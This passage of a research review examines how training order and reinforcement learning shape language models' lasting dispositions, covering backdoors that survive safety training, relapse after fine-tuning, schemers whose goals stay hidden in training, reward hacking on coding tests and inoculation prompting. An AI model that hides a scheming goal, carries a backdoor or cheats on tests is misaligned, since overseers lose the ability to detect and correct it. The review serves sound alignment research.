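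Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning copies of one language model on two datasets, one that favours a proxy and one that favours the intended goal. Half the copies would get the proxy data first and half would get it last. All of them would then train on the same further data, in which the two goals agree, and be tested in situations where the goals call for different actions. With several random seeds for each order, researchers could tell whether the order had a lasting effect beyond chance. Comparing whole stages, such as pretraining and post-training, is harder because they also differ in the amount and kind of data.

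## Do later training stages replace earlier dispositions?

A *base model* is a language model that has only been through pretraining. *Supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT, then trains it to imitate example answers, and *preference optimisation* trains it to favour better answers over worse ones. These later stages may replace the base model's dispositions, or they may leave them in place and only add new ones on top.

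Testing the finished model's behaviour may not show whether fine-tuning replaced an earlier disposition or only outweighed it. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse a harmful request is the sum of a number p from pretraining and a number q that only fine-tuning adds, and the model refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(p+q))). The base model has p = −3 and q = 0, so it refuses 5% of the time. Fine-tuning could bring refusals to 95% either by raising p to 3 or by leaving p alone and raising q to 6. If later, unrelated training halves q, the first model still refuses 95% of the time, but the second refuses only 50% of the time.

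If old behaviour returns after a little further training, later training may have covered the earlier disposition without replacing it. A fast return is weak evidence unless researchers compare the model with one that never had the disposition, because the model may just learn the new data quickly. It would also be evidence of a remaining disposition if two models that behave alike diverged under the same further training. Researchers can also look for traces of the old disposition inside the network, though the model may not use them.

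### Backdoors that survive safety training

The best-known demonstration that earlier dispositions can persist is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained language models with *backdoors*, so that the models behaved normally until a trigger, often an innocuous one, appeared in the input. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the harmful behaviour persisted through SFT, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

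It is not very surprising that triggered behavior survives ordinary safety training. If the trigger never appears in the safety data, the model's behavior after the trigger doesn't affect the loss, so only side effects of other updates can change that behavior. Adversarial training is a harder test, but it has to find the trigger or something close to it.

The usual objection is that the researchers implanted the backdoors themselves. Their experiment shows that such a disposition can last once a model has it, but not that normal training would produce one. The result is still relevant to Hubinger's crystallisation argument that a schemer's goal stops changing once it no longer affects performance. The analogy is loose, though, because a backdoor is dormant during safety training, whereas a schemer would be using its goal to decide how to behave. Updates might therefore disturb the goal more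 easily.

### A pull back towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a general reason to expect relapse. They treat a language model as a compression scheme, since a model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits. A model of limited size must divide its capacity among its datasets, and the largest gets most of it. They derive that a little further fine-tuning worsens the compression of each dataset roughly in inverse proportion to its size. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data should deteriorate about 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They call this *elasticity*, after two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

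The theorem describes a model trained on all the datasets together, so it would make the same prediction if the alignment data had come first. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

They ran two sets of experiments. In the first, they divided SFT into three equal parts and saved the model after each. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training later versions on earlier answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and three datasets. Some gaps were large (0.227 against 0.323) and others negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two losses were also measured on different texts, so the earlier versions' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

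The second set of experiments tested relapse directly by fine-tuning models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews or safe answers), and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models, tested with Qwen at 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining, tested with TinyLlama at 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

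These models trained on the opposite of what they had learned rather than on neutral data, so the drop reflects both reversion and new learning. Reversion also doesn't easily explain why the models with the most positive training ended up worst. Perhaps the extra reviews made the difference between praise and criticism easier for the models to use, so a few examples could reverse what they had learned.

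### Matched models that diverge

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) used neutral later training and a proper control. They made six copies of a one-billion-parameter model after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as web text, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six copies then received the same SFT on 100,000 examples, which included refusal training.

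After SFT, the copies scored within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. Lu and colleagues then trained all of them on the same 60,000 pairs of answers with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The pairs were meant to make the models more helpful, but as a side effect the models refused less. Averaged over three tests, refusal fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and 24.0 in the safety-text copy.

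The same thing happened under GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and learns from the differences in their rewards. Both copies learned equally well to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and by only 6.1 in the safety-text copy.

Two models can pass the same tests and still differ in a way that determines how later training changes them. Exposure to refusal language doesn't explain this difference, because a copy trained on model rules and discussions of alignment had more of that language in its training data but wasn't consistently protected.

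But adding 500 million tokens of ordinary web text after the safety text erased the protection, although the reverse order preserved it. The protection also shrank as pretraining grew longer. With the same 500 million tokens, the benefit of the safety text was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, 3.0 after 504 billion (with a standard deviation of 4.5) and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The remaining disposition was not very discriminating, since the safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the answers were.

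### Which stage sets a model's opinions

Refusal is one narrow habit, but *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' opinions on 11 topics through post-training. The study used 550 questions and base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Another language model classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

SFT quickly shifted models' opinions toward those in its training data. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, were neutral. SFT on WildChat raised a 3-billion-parameter model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. In Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive, and SFT on Alpaca made the same model more supportive.

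Preference optimisation on two popular datasets then changed opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which slightly understates it, since one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style and seldom in values, so they provide little training signal for changing opinions. The researchers also built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, and DPO on these pairs raised support for immigration by 0.53.

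With the same pairs, a reinforcement learning method called PPO barely changed opinions. PPO penalizes moving away from the SFT model, and weakening this penalty allowed larger changes. The earlier opinions persisted here because the developers' algorithm limited the change, so this result is weak evidence about whether networks resist change by themselves.

### Reversing an opinion

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a later training stage can undo an opinion learned in an earlier one. They chose survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answer differently, and varied the share of each group's answers in the training data. They compared five sequences: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order.

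Only the last two differ purely in order, and order mattered. Models usually became more one-sided than their data. This amplification was weakest when GRPO came after DPO and stayed strong when DPO came last. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that GRPO gets little training signal. If a model gives the same answer 99% of the time, eight sampled answers all agree in about 92% of cases, and GRPO then has no reward differences to learn from. If the model instead splits 60/40 between two answers, all eight agree in only about 2% of cases.

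They then took eleven versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, whose agreement with Democrats over Republicans ranged from 0 to 0.99, and tried to bring each one back to the middle. A second round of SFT succeeded for every version when the new data were between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, so removing a strong preference required data in which a clear majority of answers opposed it. In some sequences with GRPO, no mixture of data brought the model back to the middle.

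They also tested how stable the resulting opinions were. The table gives the share of answers that switched to the other party's view when they prompted the model to ignore earlier instructions, scaled down the parameter changes from the last training stage, or fine-tuned the model further on the other party's answers.

| Preference after first stage → after last | Prompt (two stages) | Last change scaled down (two stages) | Further fine-tuning (two stages) | Further fine-tuning (three stages) |
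|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic → Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% | 28% |
| Republican → Democratic | 2% | 59% | 37% | 83% |
| Republican → Republican | 2% | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| Dem. → Republican | 6% | 48% | 35% | 62% |

Scaling down the last stage partly restores the earlier model by construction. Further fine-tuning is a more informative test, and it has the control that the film-review experiment lacked. Models that had once been Republican returned to Republican answers much more readily than models that had been Democratic throughout, particularly after three stages. This would be expected if later training covered the earlier disposition without replacing it. However, "Democratic" here covers any model with an agreement score above 0.6, so the once-Republican models may have leaned less strongly Democratic before the further fine-tuning.

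### How much a model gives way, and where

A general disposition can also persist while its details change. *Sycophancy*, the tendency to give way to a user who offers no new evidence, seems to work like this. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured it in 741 saved versions of models from 30 training histories, many of them from early pretraining. They presented a moral question, wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, and had the user disagree. They compared how often the model changed the verdict after the disagreement and after a neutral remark.

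In most of the training histories, models already changed their verdicts in response to disagreement before post-training. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, disagreement raised the probability of a changed verdict by 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage and by 0.59 2,000 steps later, after developers had added data containing instructions. In Apertus, the effect stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. Post-training raised the average effect in some models and lowered it in others, typically by about 0.11.

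Models give way to a user's pressure more on some questions than on others. Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier version's pattern predicted the finished model's, beyond what its answers without pressure could predict. On a scale where 1 is perfect, base models typically scored 0.03. SFT versions of OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 scored between 0.39 and 0.89, and versions after DPO scored higher. Two finished models from the same base could differ sharply. On one moral question, the user's disagreement raised the probability of a changed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 in one model and from 0.49 to 0.60 in the other.

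Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept much more of the base model's pattern, with scores of 0.33 to 0.94. Together with the experiments on opinions, this suggests that SFT causes most of the change. But these scores come from models that various developers had already trained, with different data, methods and lengths of training, so they can't isolate the cause.

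### Stories about AI in the pretraining data

Pretraining text includes much writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether such text affects a model's own behaviour. It compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary data and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

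They then presented scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to the current model's values. Some scenarios matched the synthetic documents and others did not.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
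| Added stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, with about 4 billion tokens of SFT and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on matching scenarios, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding 500 million tokens of the stories only at the very end of pretraining had a similar effect, with 15.2% misaligned choices after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the stories were included throughout.

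After post-training, the model that had read the bad stories throughout pretraining was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a lot of bad behaviour early on makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, the model kept an understanding of misbehaviour rather than a tendency to misbehave. But when they added the bad stories later, the increase in misalignment survived post-training.

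This was an easy test of persistence, because the safety data in post-training mostly concerned toxic content and misuse, not deception or power-seeking. Each condition also had only one training run, so differences between seeds could explain some of the smaller gaps, though hardly the gap between 9% and 34%. The models chose between two written options, which is very different from acting on a goal. The good stories also did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

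### How much later training it takes

The experiments differ so much in scale that it helps to set the later training beside what was left.

| Earlier disposition | Parameters | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour from stories about AI | 6.9 billion | 4 billion tokens of SFT, 270,000 preference pairs | Most of the advantage |
| Resistance to losing refusal | 1 billion | 100,000 SFT examples, then DPO | About 8 points of protection |
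| The same | 1 billion | 500 million tokens of web text first | Little or none |
| Opinions from SFT | 3 to 8 billion | Three passes through ordinary preference data | Most |
| Party preference from SFT | 8 billion | Balanced DPO | Most |
| The same | 8 billion | Balanced SFT on the same questions | None visible in answers |

The amount of later training alone doesn't explain these results. Four billion tokens of SFT left the effect of the stories largely in place, while a much smaller second round of SFT neutralised a party preference. This may be because the second round trained on the very questions where the model expressed the preference. Safety data about toxicity create little gradient pressure to change how a model answers questions about power, just as safety data without the trigger create little pressure to remove a backdoor. There would likewise be little pressure to change any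 training-compatible goal, whether it is the intended goal or a proxy.

The effect of scale is less clear. Ji and colleagues found a stronger pull towards pretraining as models and pretraining datasets grew, whereas Lu and colleagues found that the imprint of the last 500 million tokens almost vanished after 4 trillion. Both findings could be true if a dataset's influence depends on its share of the total. The bulk of pretraining would then become harder to override, and any small addition, including a developer's alignment text, would have less effect.

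Hardly any of this evidence covers long reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, although they describe it as common at leading companies, and Lu and colleagues used only 4,000 training problems in their main test of it.

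## How does a reinforcement learner's own behaviour shape its goals?

In reinforcement learning, a model's policy (its rule for choosing actions) also determines its training data. By contrast, a language model learning to predict text gets the same next document whether or not it guesses a word correctly. In reinforcement learning, only actions that the model tries can earn reward. Rewarded actions become more likely, so the model tries them more often and gathers more data about them. Researchers call data from a model's own current behaviour *on-policy*.

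*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes how this loop can cause an agent to go through a series of plateaus, learning one thing at a time even when it would do better to learn several together. The loop could also affect which goal an agent ends up with, because an agent that finds one rewarded strategy early may rarely try another that works just as well.

### When two strategies work equally well

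Suppose a model has only two strategies, A and B, which both earn a reward of 1. It starts out choosing A 90% of the time. In a *softmax policy*, each strategy has a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. The simplest learning rule makes whatever the model just tried more likely, in proportion to the reward. With a step size of 0.1, trying A raises A's score by 0.01 and lowers B's by 0.01. Trying B raises B's score by 0.09 and lowers A's by 0.09. Trying B changes the scores nine times as much but happens a ninth as often, so the expected change in each score is zero.

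Chance still changes the scores in any single run. The changes get smaller as one strategy takes over, so a run that has drifted towards A or B can stay there for a long time. Most methods subtract a *baseline*, such as the average reward, from each reward. Here every reward equals the average, so with this baseline the scores never change.

The expected gap widens once the model can also fail. Suppose it starts with A at 45% and B at 5%, and fails the other 50% of the time, earning 0. The odds of A against B are still 9 to 1. The expected change in each score is now

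step size × probability × (reward − average reward)

The average reward is 0.5, so the first step raises A's score by 0.0225 and B's by 0.0025, and lowers the score for failure. A's score rises nine times as much as B's because the model tries A nine times as often. Repeating the expected update gives the following results.

| Steps | A | B | Failure | Odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 5% | 50% | 9 to 1 |
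| 100 | 90% | 3.0% | 6.7% | 31 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 98.6% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 110 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.05% | 350 to 1 |

B becomes rarer although it never fails. A baseline doesn't change these expected updates, only the noise around them.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove the general result for softmax policies that follow the exact gradient. The probabilities of strategies that earn less than the best ones fall towards zero. Among the best strategies, any initial lead keeps growing.

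Sampling noise can lead a policy to favour one of two equally good strategies. In simulations from Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026), runs that began with two such strategies at equal probability ended with very different mixtures, depending on what the policy happened to try first. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the differences between runs.

### Selecting among behaviours the model already has

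To test part of this, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with a billion parameters to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. The questions differed only in their labels. They then used reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A-labelled questions and fell from 40% to zero on B-labelled ones. Training on B-labelled questions instead selected Bob.

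The model could still answer B-labelled questions, since the questions themselves were the same. But Alice earned more than Bob on the training questions, so the experiment confirms that reinforcement learning selects the better-rewarded behaviour. It does not test whether one behaviour's lead grows when both behaviours earn the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues also put both characters into the model themselves.

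In less artificial conditions, training doesn't always select the behaviour that was most common at the start. *Echo Chamber* (2025) reports on models pretrained on several collections of worked mathematics problems, each with its own style. One model began reinforcement learning with 62% of its solutions in one style and 28% in another, yet converged on the second within one pass through the training data. After the researchers doubled the amount of the first style in pretraining, the model converged on the first style instead and performed worse, although its initial mixture of styles was similar. In most runs, the model converged on the style that performed best after pretraining. The outcome therefore depends on differences in reward, which the example of A and B left out, as well as on starting probability.

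### Early luck and early experience

Work on games and simulated robots had shown years earlier how much reinforcement learning can depend on chance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated runner ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like results from different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the papers Henderson's team had reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

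The p-value probably overstates the strength of the evidence, because neighbouring points on a learning curve aren't independent and there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five. The experiment also measured reward, not goals, and it doesn't isolate the feedback loop, because a seed changes the starting parameters as well as the actions an agent tries.

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines "primacy bias" as an agent's tendency to overfit its first experiences in a way that damages later learning. In the paper's most extreme test, an agent learning to run on four legs collected 100 data points and made 100,000 updates on them before normal training resumed. It still had not recovered after collecting almost a million new data points.

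Such a failure could occur because the agent's poor behaviour produces data it can't learn much from, or because its network can't learn even from good data. To find out which, Nikishin and colleagues took an agent that performed badly because it made nine updates per step instead of the usual one. They gave its stored experience to a new agent with random parameters, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The data were therefore good enough, and the problem lay in the first agent's network. The feedback loop can make this problem worse, since an agent that doesn't improve keeps collecting less useful experience.

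They proposed periodically resetting part or all of the network while keeping the stored experience. In one set of simulated control tasks, this raised average scores from 501 to 656 with one algorithm and from 569 to 762 with another. In tasks without a noticeable primacy bias, performance dipped after each reset and recovered within a few thousand steps. Early experience therefore had a strong influence, but developers could reverse it if they were willing to discard what the network had learned.

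The closest evidence about preferences still comes from Brown and Young's maze agents. When the objects rewarded in two successive stages shared a feature, such as colour, the agents came to value that feature more. They valued the second object's new feature much less than they would have if the objects had shared nothing, an effect that resembles gradient starvation. Swapping the order of the two stages could substantially change an agent's final preferences.

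### Solutions close to the starting model

Language models already have many behaviours when reinforcement learning begins, and on-policy training tends to keep most of them. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning across dozens of settings. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning did better on unrelated tests of earlier abilities. On mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of earlier abilities.

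Shenfeld and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far each model's answers on the new task differed from the original model's. This distance predicted forgetting, whichever training method was used. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning reached the same performance with a smaller change, and they call this tendency to find nearby solutions "RL's Razor".

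Two differences between the methods could explain the preference. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers (on-policy data), and it also makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations on the science questions. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like full reinforcement learning, while a method that used other models' wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The difference therefore came from on-policy data rather than negative examples. The data also need to be updated as the model changes. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that supervised training on answers from the initial model alone was not enough to prevent forgetting, but that collecting new answers at every pass greatly reduced it.

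Shenfeld and colleagues also have a theorem that if reward is either 0 or 1, then under certain conditions policy-gradient training converges to the fully successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting one. In the example with A, B and failure, that policy chooses A 90% of the time and B 10%, which preserves the original odds of A to B. In the softmax calculation, however, A took over almost completely. The results differ because the theorem treats training as a series of idealised projections, in which the model fits each re-weighted set of its own answers as closely as it can, and ordinary gradient steps don't do this.

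The 90–10 mixture and always choosing A are about equally close to the starting model, with KL divergences of 0.69 and 0.80 nats, while always choosing B is much further away at 3.0 nats. Both results therefore predict that training will stay near the starting model, but they differ on whether a less common strategy survives, which matters a great deal if that strategy is the intended one.

RL's Razor fits Huang and Cai's finding that models trained with reinforcement learning straight after pretraining kept more of their earlier tendency to give way to users. But Shenfeld and colleagues tested abilities, not goals, and don't know whether their result holds in the largest models.

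### Motives that carry over from task to task

In the examples so far, a strategy is reinforced only by its own success. A general motive could also be reinforced by its success on other tasks. A 2026 post, *Physics of RL*, works out when this would favour *reward-seeking*, the habit of reasoning about how to get reward and acting on that reasoning. The term also covers schemers, since the model might want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The post formalises part of the argument in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*.

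In each training environment, let p be the probability that the model reasons about reward, s its average reward when it does, and l its average reward when it relies on habits specific to that environment. Its expected reward is

p × s + (1 − p) × l

Training raises p wherever s is greater than l. It also improves both skills, each in proportion to how often the model uses it. Reward-seeking can therefore win in a single environment either because it works better from the start, or because it starts out no better but improves quickly enough to overtake the local habits. The second route is harder when reward-seeking is rare, because the model gets little practice at it.

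Training in more environments can make up for a low starting probability of reward-seeking. If each increase in reward-seeking in one environment carries over to every other at a tenth of its strength, then with 100 environments the combined increase in each is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times what a single environment would give. A habit that doesn't transfer between environments doesn't get this boost. The post defines the *critical diversity* as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates after training. The "scaling laws" in its subtitle describe how, in its simulations, the critical diversity rises as the starting probability falls, along a nearly straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

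These results come from equations that nobody has yet fitted to real training runs. The model sorts all reasoning into two kinds and assumes that getting better at a task through habit doesn't help a reward-seeker do it. The author calls this assumption unrealistic and expects that relaxing it would make reward-seeking more likely. One reader suggested adding a penalty for learning each skill, since a reward-seeker that still needs all the local skills may gain little from also thinking about reward.

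The same reader noted that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. The argument applies to any motive that is useful in many environments and improves quickly, which may include trying to do what the user wants. Varied training would then discourage narrow habits without determining which general motive replaces them. Reward-seeking would have an advantage over the intended motive mainly where the reward is wrong, for example where cheating on a test earns more reward than solving the problem.

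### Can more training wash it out?

One view is that this feedback loop between a model's behaviour and its training will be the main source of path dependence that matters for safety. Reinforcement learning has the loop by design, while ordinary pretraining lacks it, and reordering pretraining text mostly had small effects. Training models on their own written reasoning extends the loop from what they do to how they think. A model that understands its training might even deliberately influence the result through what it chooses to try.

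The main reason for doubt is that training can correct an early lead if the strategies earn different rewards. In the softmax model, the strategy with the highest reward always wins eventually, but this can take a very long time. Geodesic considers a model that earns 0.8 on average by doing its tasks honestly and 1 by cheating. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest strategy first and moves to cheating later. With only these two strategies and a step size of 0.1, cheating takes about 2,700 expected updates to grow from 1% to 50% of answers, and about 250,000 if it starts at 0.01%. When only 0.01% of answers involve cheating, about one in 160 batches of 64 answers would contain any, so a real run might not discover it for a long time.

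Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that an answer with a mediocre reward can keep a policy from learning the best answer for an arbitrarily long time if the mediocre answer is more likely at the start. Giving credit for partly correct answers can therefore slow learning when the model already produces many of them. Their proof covers simplified policies with a single input and exact gradients, but they also found this effect of partial credit in experiments.

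*Exploration* means trying actions that the policy doesn't currently favour, and more of it shortens the delay. Developers can encourage it with a bonus for varied behaviour, which also moves equally rewarded actions back towards equal probability. But the bonus applies only to outputs, so it can't distinguish an honest model from a schemer that behaves the same way in training.

Geodesic applies the softmax model to motives instead of strategies. An aligned and a misaligned motive that lead to the same actions in training earn the same reward. Whichever motive starts out more likely therefore increases its lead with more training of the same kind, and the record of rewards looks the same whichever one it is.

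The two motives may rarely earn exactly equal reward, however. Geodesic points out that a scheming model might sometimes defect during training, which would give the honest motive a small advantage even if it started far behind. If defection reduces the schemer's reward by 0.1%, the two-strategy calculation implies that the honest motive would need an average of about 540,000 updates to grow from 1% to 50%. A schemer careful enough to lose no reward would keep its lead.

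## Can developers choose the inductive bias?

The most direct way to make a model learn the intended goal is to add training examples that rule out other goals, but developers can't always find or build such examples. Several other methods are meant to change which solution training selects while still training the same behaviour.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction to the training examples that explicitly requests the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of the Spanish examples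 only, the model learned to answer in French and never used Spanish. Doing the same with only the French examples had the opposite result.

They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising, so the model is under less pressure to change its behaviour everywhere. A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the log-odds of a Spanish answer are g + c, where g applies in every conversation and c only when the training instruction is present. The model starts with g = −4.6, so it uses Spanish 1% of the time, and training continues until it uses Spanish 99.9% of the time. Each step raises g and c equally, because the loss depends only on their sum.

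| Instruction during training | Spanish with the instruction, before training | Spanish without the instruction, after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.9% |
| Unrelated to Spanish | 1% | 76% |
| "You always speak in Spanish" | 99% | 3% |

With no instruction, g has to rise by 11.5. An unrelated instruction accounts for half of that rise. With the Spanish instruction, the sum only has to rise by 2.3, and g accounts for half of that.

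Tan and colleagues' other experiments mostly fit this explanation. After they taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, the instruction "You are Bob" inoculated it against Spanish. "You are Alice" worked less well against capital letters, although they had taught the model that Alice writes in capitals. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

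Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model only on coding solutions that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model still wrote more correct solutions than before training. Across four other experiments, instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally gave better protection against learning it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. But small changes in wording could make a large difference. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

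### When the model earns reward by cheating

In reinforcement learning, an instruction to cheat also changes what the model tries. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so honest solutions would fail. Without an inoculation prompt, which describes cheating as acceptable, models that learned to cheat also became more misaligned elsewhere, for example in a test where the model could frame a colleague for breaking the rules. With the prompt, models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

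The result, from five runs per condition, reproduces an earlier one by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues, who used other models and saw no measurable benefit. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

It is less clear whether the cheating itself stops when developers remove the instruction. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the instruction and almost never without it. In coding experiments from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still cheated in 23.3% to 45.1% of cases, depending on the test prompt. Unprotected models cheated in 49.8% of cases when tested with their training prompt.

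### Behaviour that waits for a prompt

In the Spanish calculation, the inoculated model still uses Spanish 99.9% of the time when the instruction is present. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that real models can keep unwanted behaviour in the same way, and that other prompts can also bring it back.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in conversations formatted like those answers. When the training prompts included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the resulting models almost never used that name. But the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers put the instruction back, and it was also substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With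 "When roleplaying, be funny!", it ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the random seed. A more specific inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code presented as educational gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when Dubiński and colleagues framed ordinary questions as teaching material. Models trained this way had previously seemed unaffected by emergent misalignment.

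A new prompt's effect seems to depend on how close it is to the training prompt inside the network. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts whose internal activity was closer to that of the inoculation context brought back more of the behaviour, and that this similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity between the texts did.

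Training a model on its own answers sometimes reduces the misalignment that an inoculation prompt triggers after training. Dubiński and colleagues used an inoculation prompt while training GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When they repeated the prompt after training, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had. A similar experiment on one of the other models they tested showed no such reduction.

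### Working on the network's internals

Developers can also supply the unwanted trait without a prompt. In *preventative steering*, they find a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, add it throughout fine-tuning, and stop adding it afterwards. In the Spanish calculation, the added direction would be a shift that training can't change. A shift of 9.2 would leave the model using Spanish 9% of the time after training, and a shift of 11.5 would leave it at the original 1%.

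With a fixed shift, there is also no prompt for the model to learn to associate with the trait. This may be why *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which replaces the inoculation prompt with a small frozen addition to the network, reports fewer surprising triggers.

*Concept ablation* removes a direction during fine-tuning instead of adding it. If h is the network's activity at some layer and v is a direction of length 1, the network continues with

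h − (h · v)v

For example, if h = (3, 2) and v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 2). Changing the first number no longer affects the loss, so SGD gets no signal through that layer to strengthen the concept. Both methods work only as well as the direction isolates the trait. Li and colleagues, for example, made a misaligned model worse by removing a direction taken from a different model.

Steering can also affect other behaviour. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that steering a finished model can weaken its refusals even when it changes the intended trait as planned. The work that recommended preventative steering for preserving abilities had not tested whether it affects refusals.

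*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduces a way to control where in the network learning happens. Developers choose which parameters each example may update and block the gradient to the rest. For instance, if they let flattering answers update only 100 particular units, they could switch those units off after training. Developers have to label some of the data, and labels can't separate two goals that both fit every example, such as "go right" and "get the coin" in the original CoinRun.

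### Choosing data on which both solutions agree

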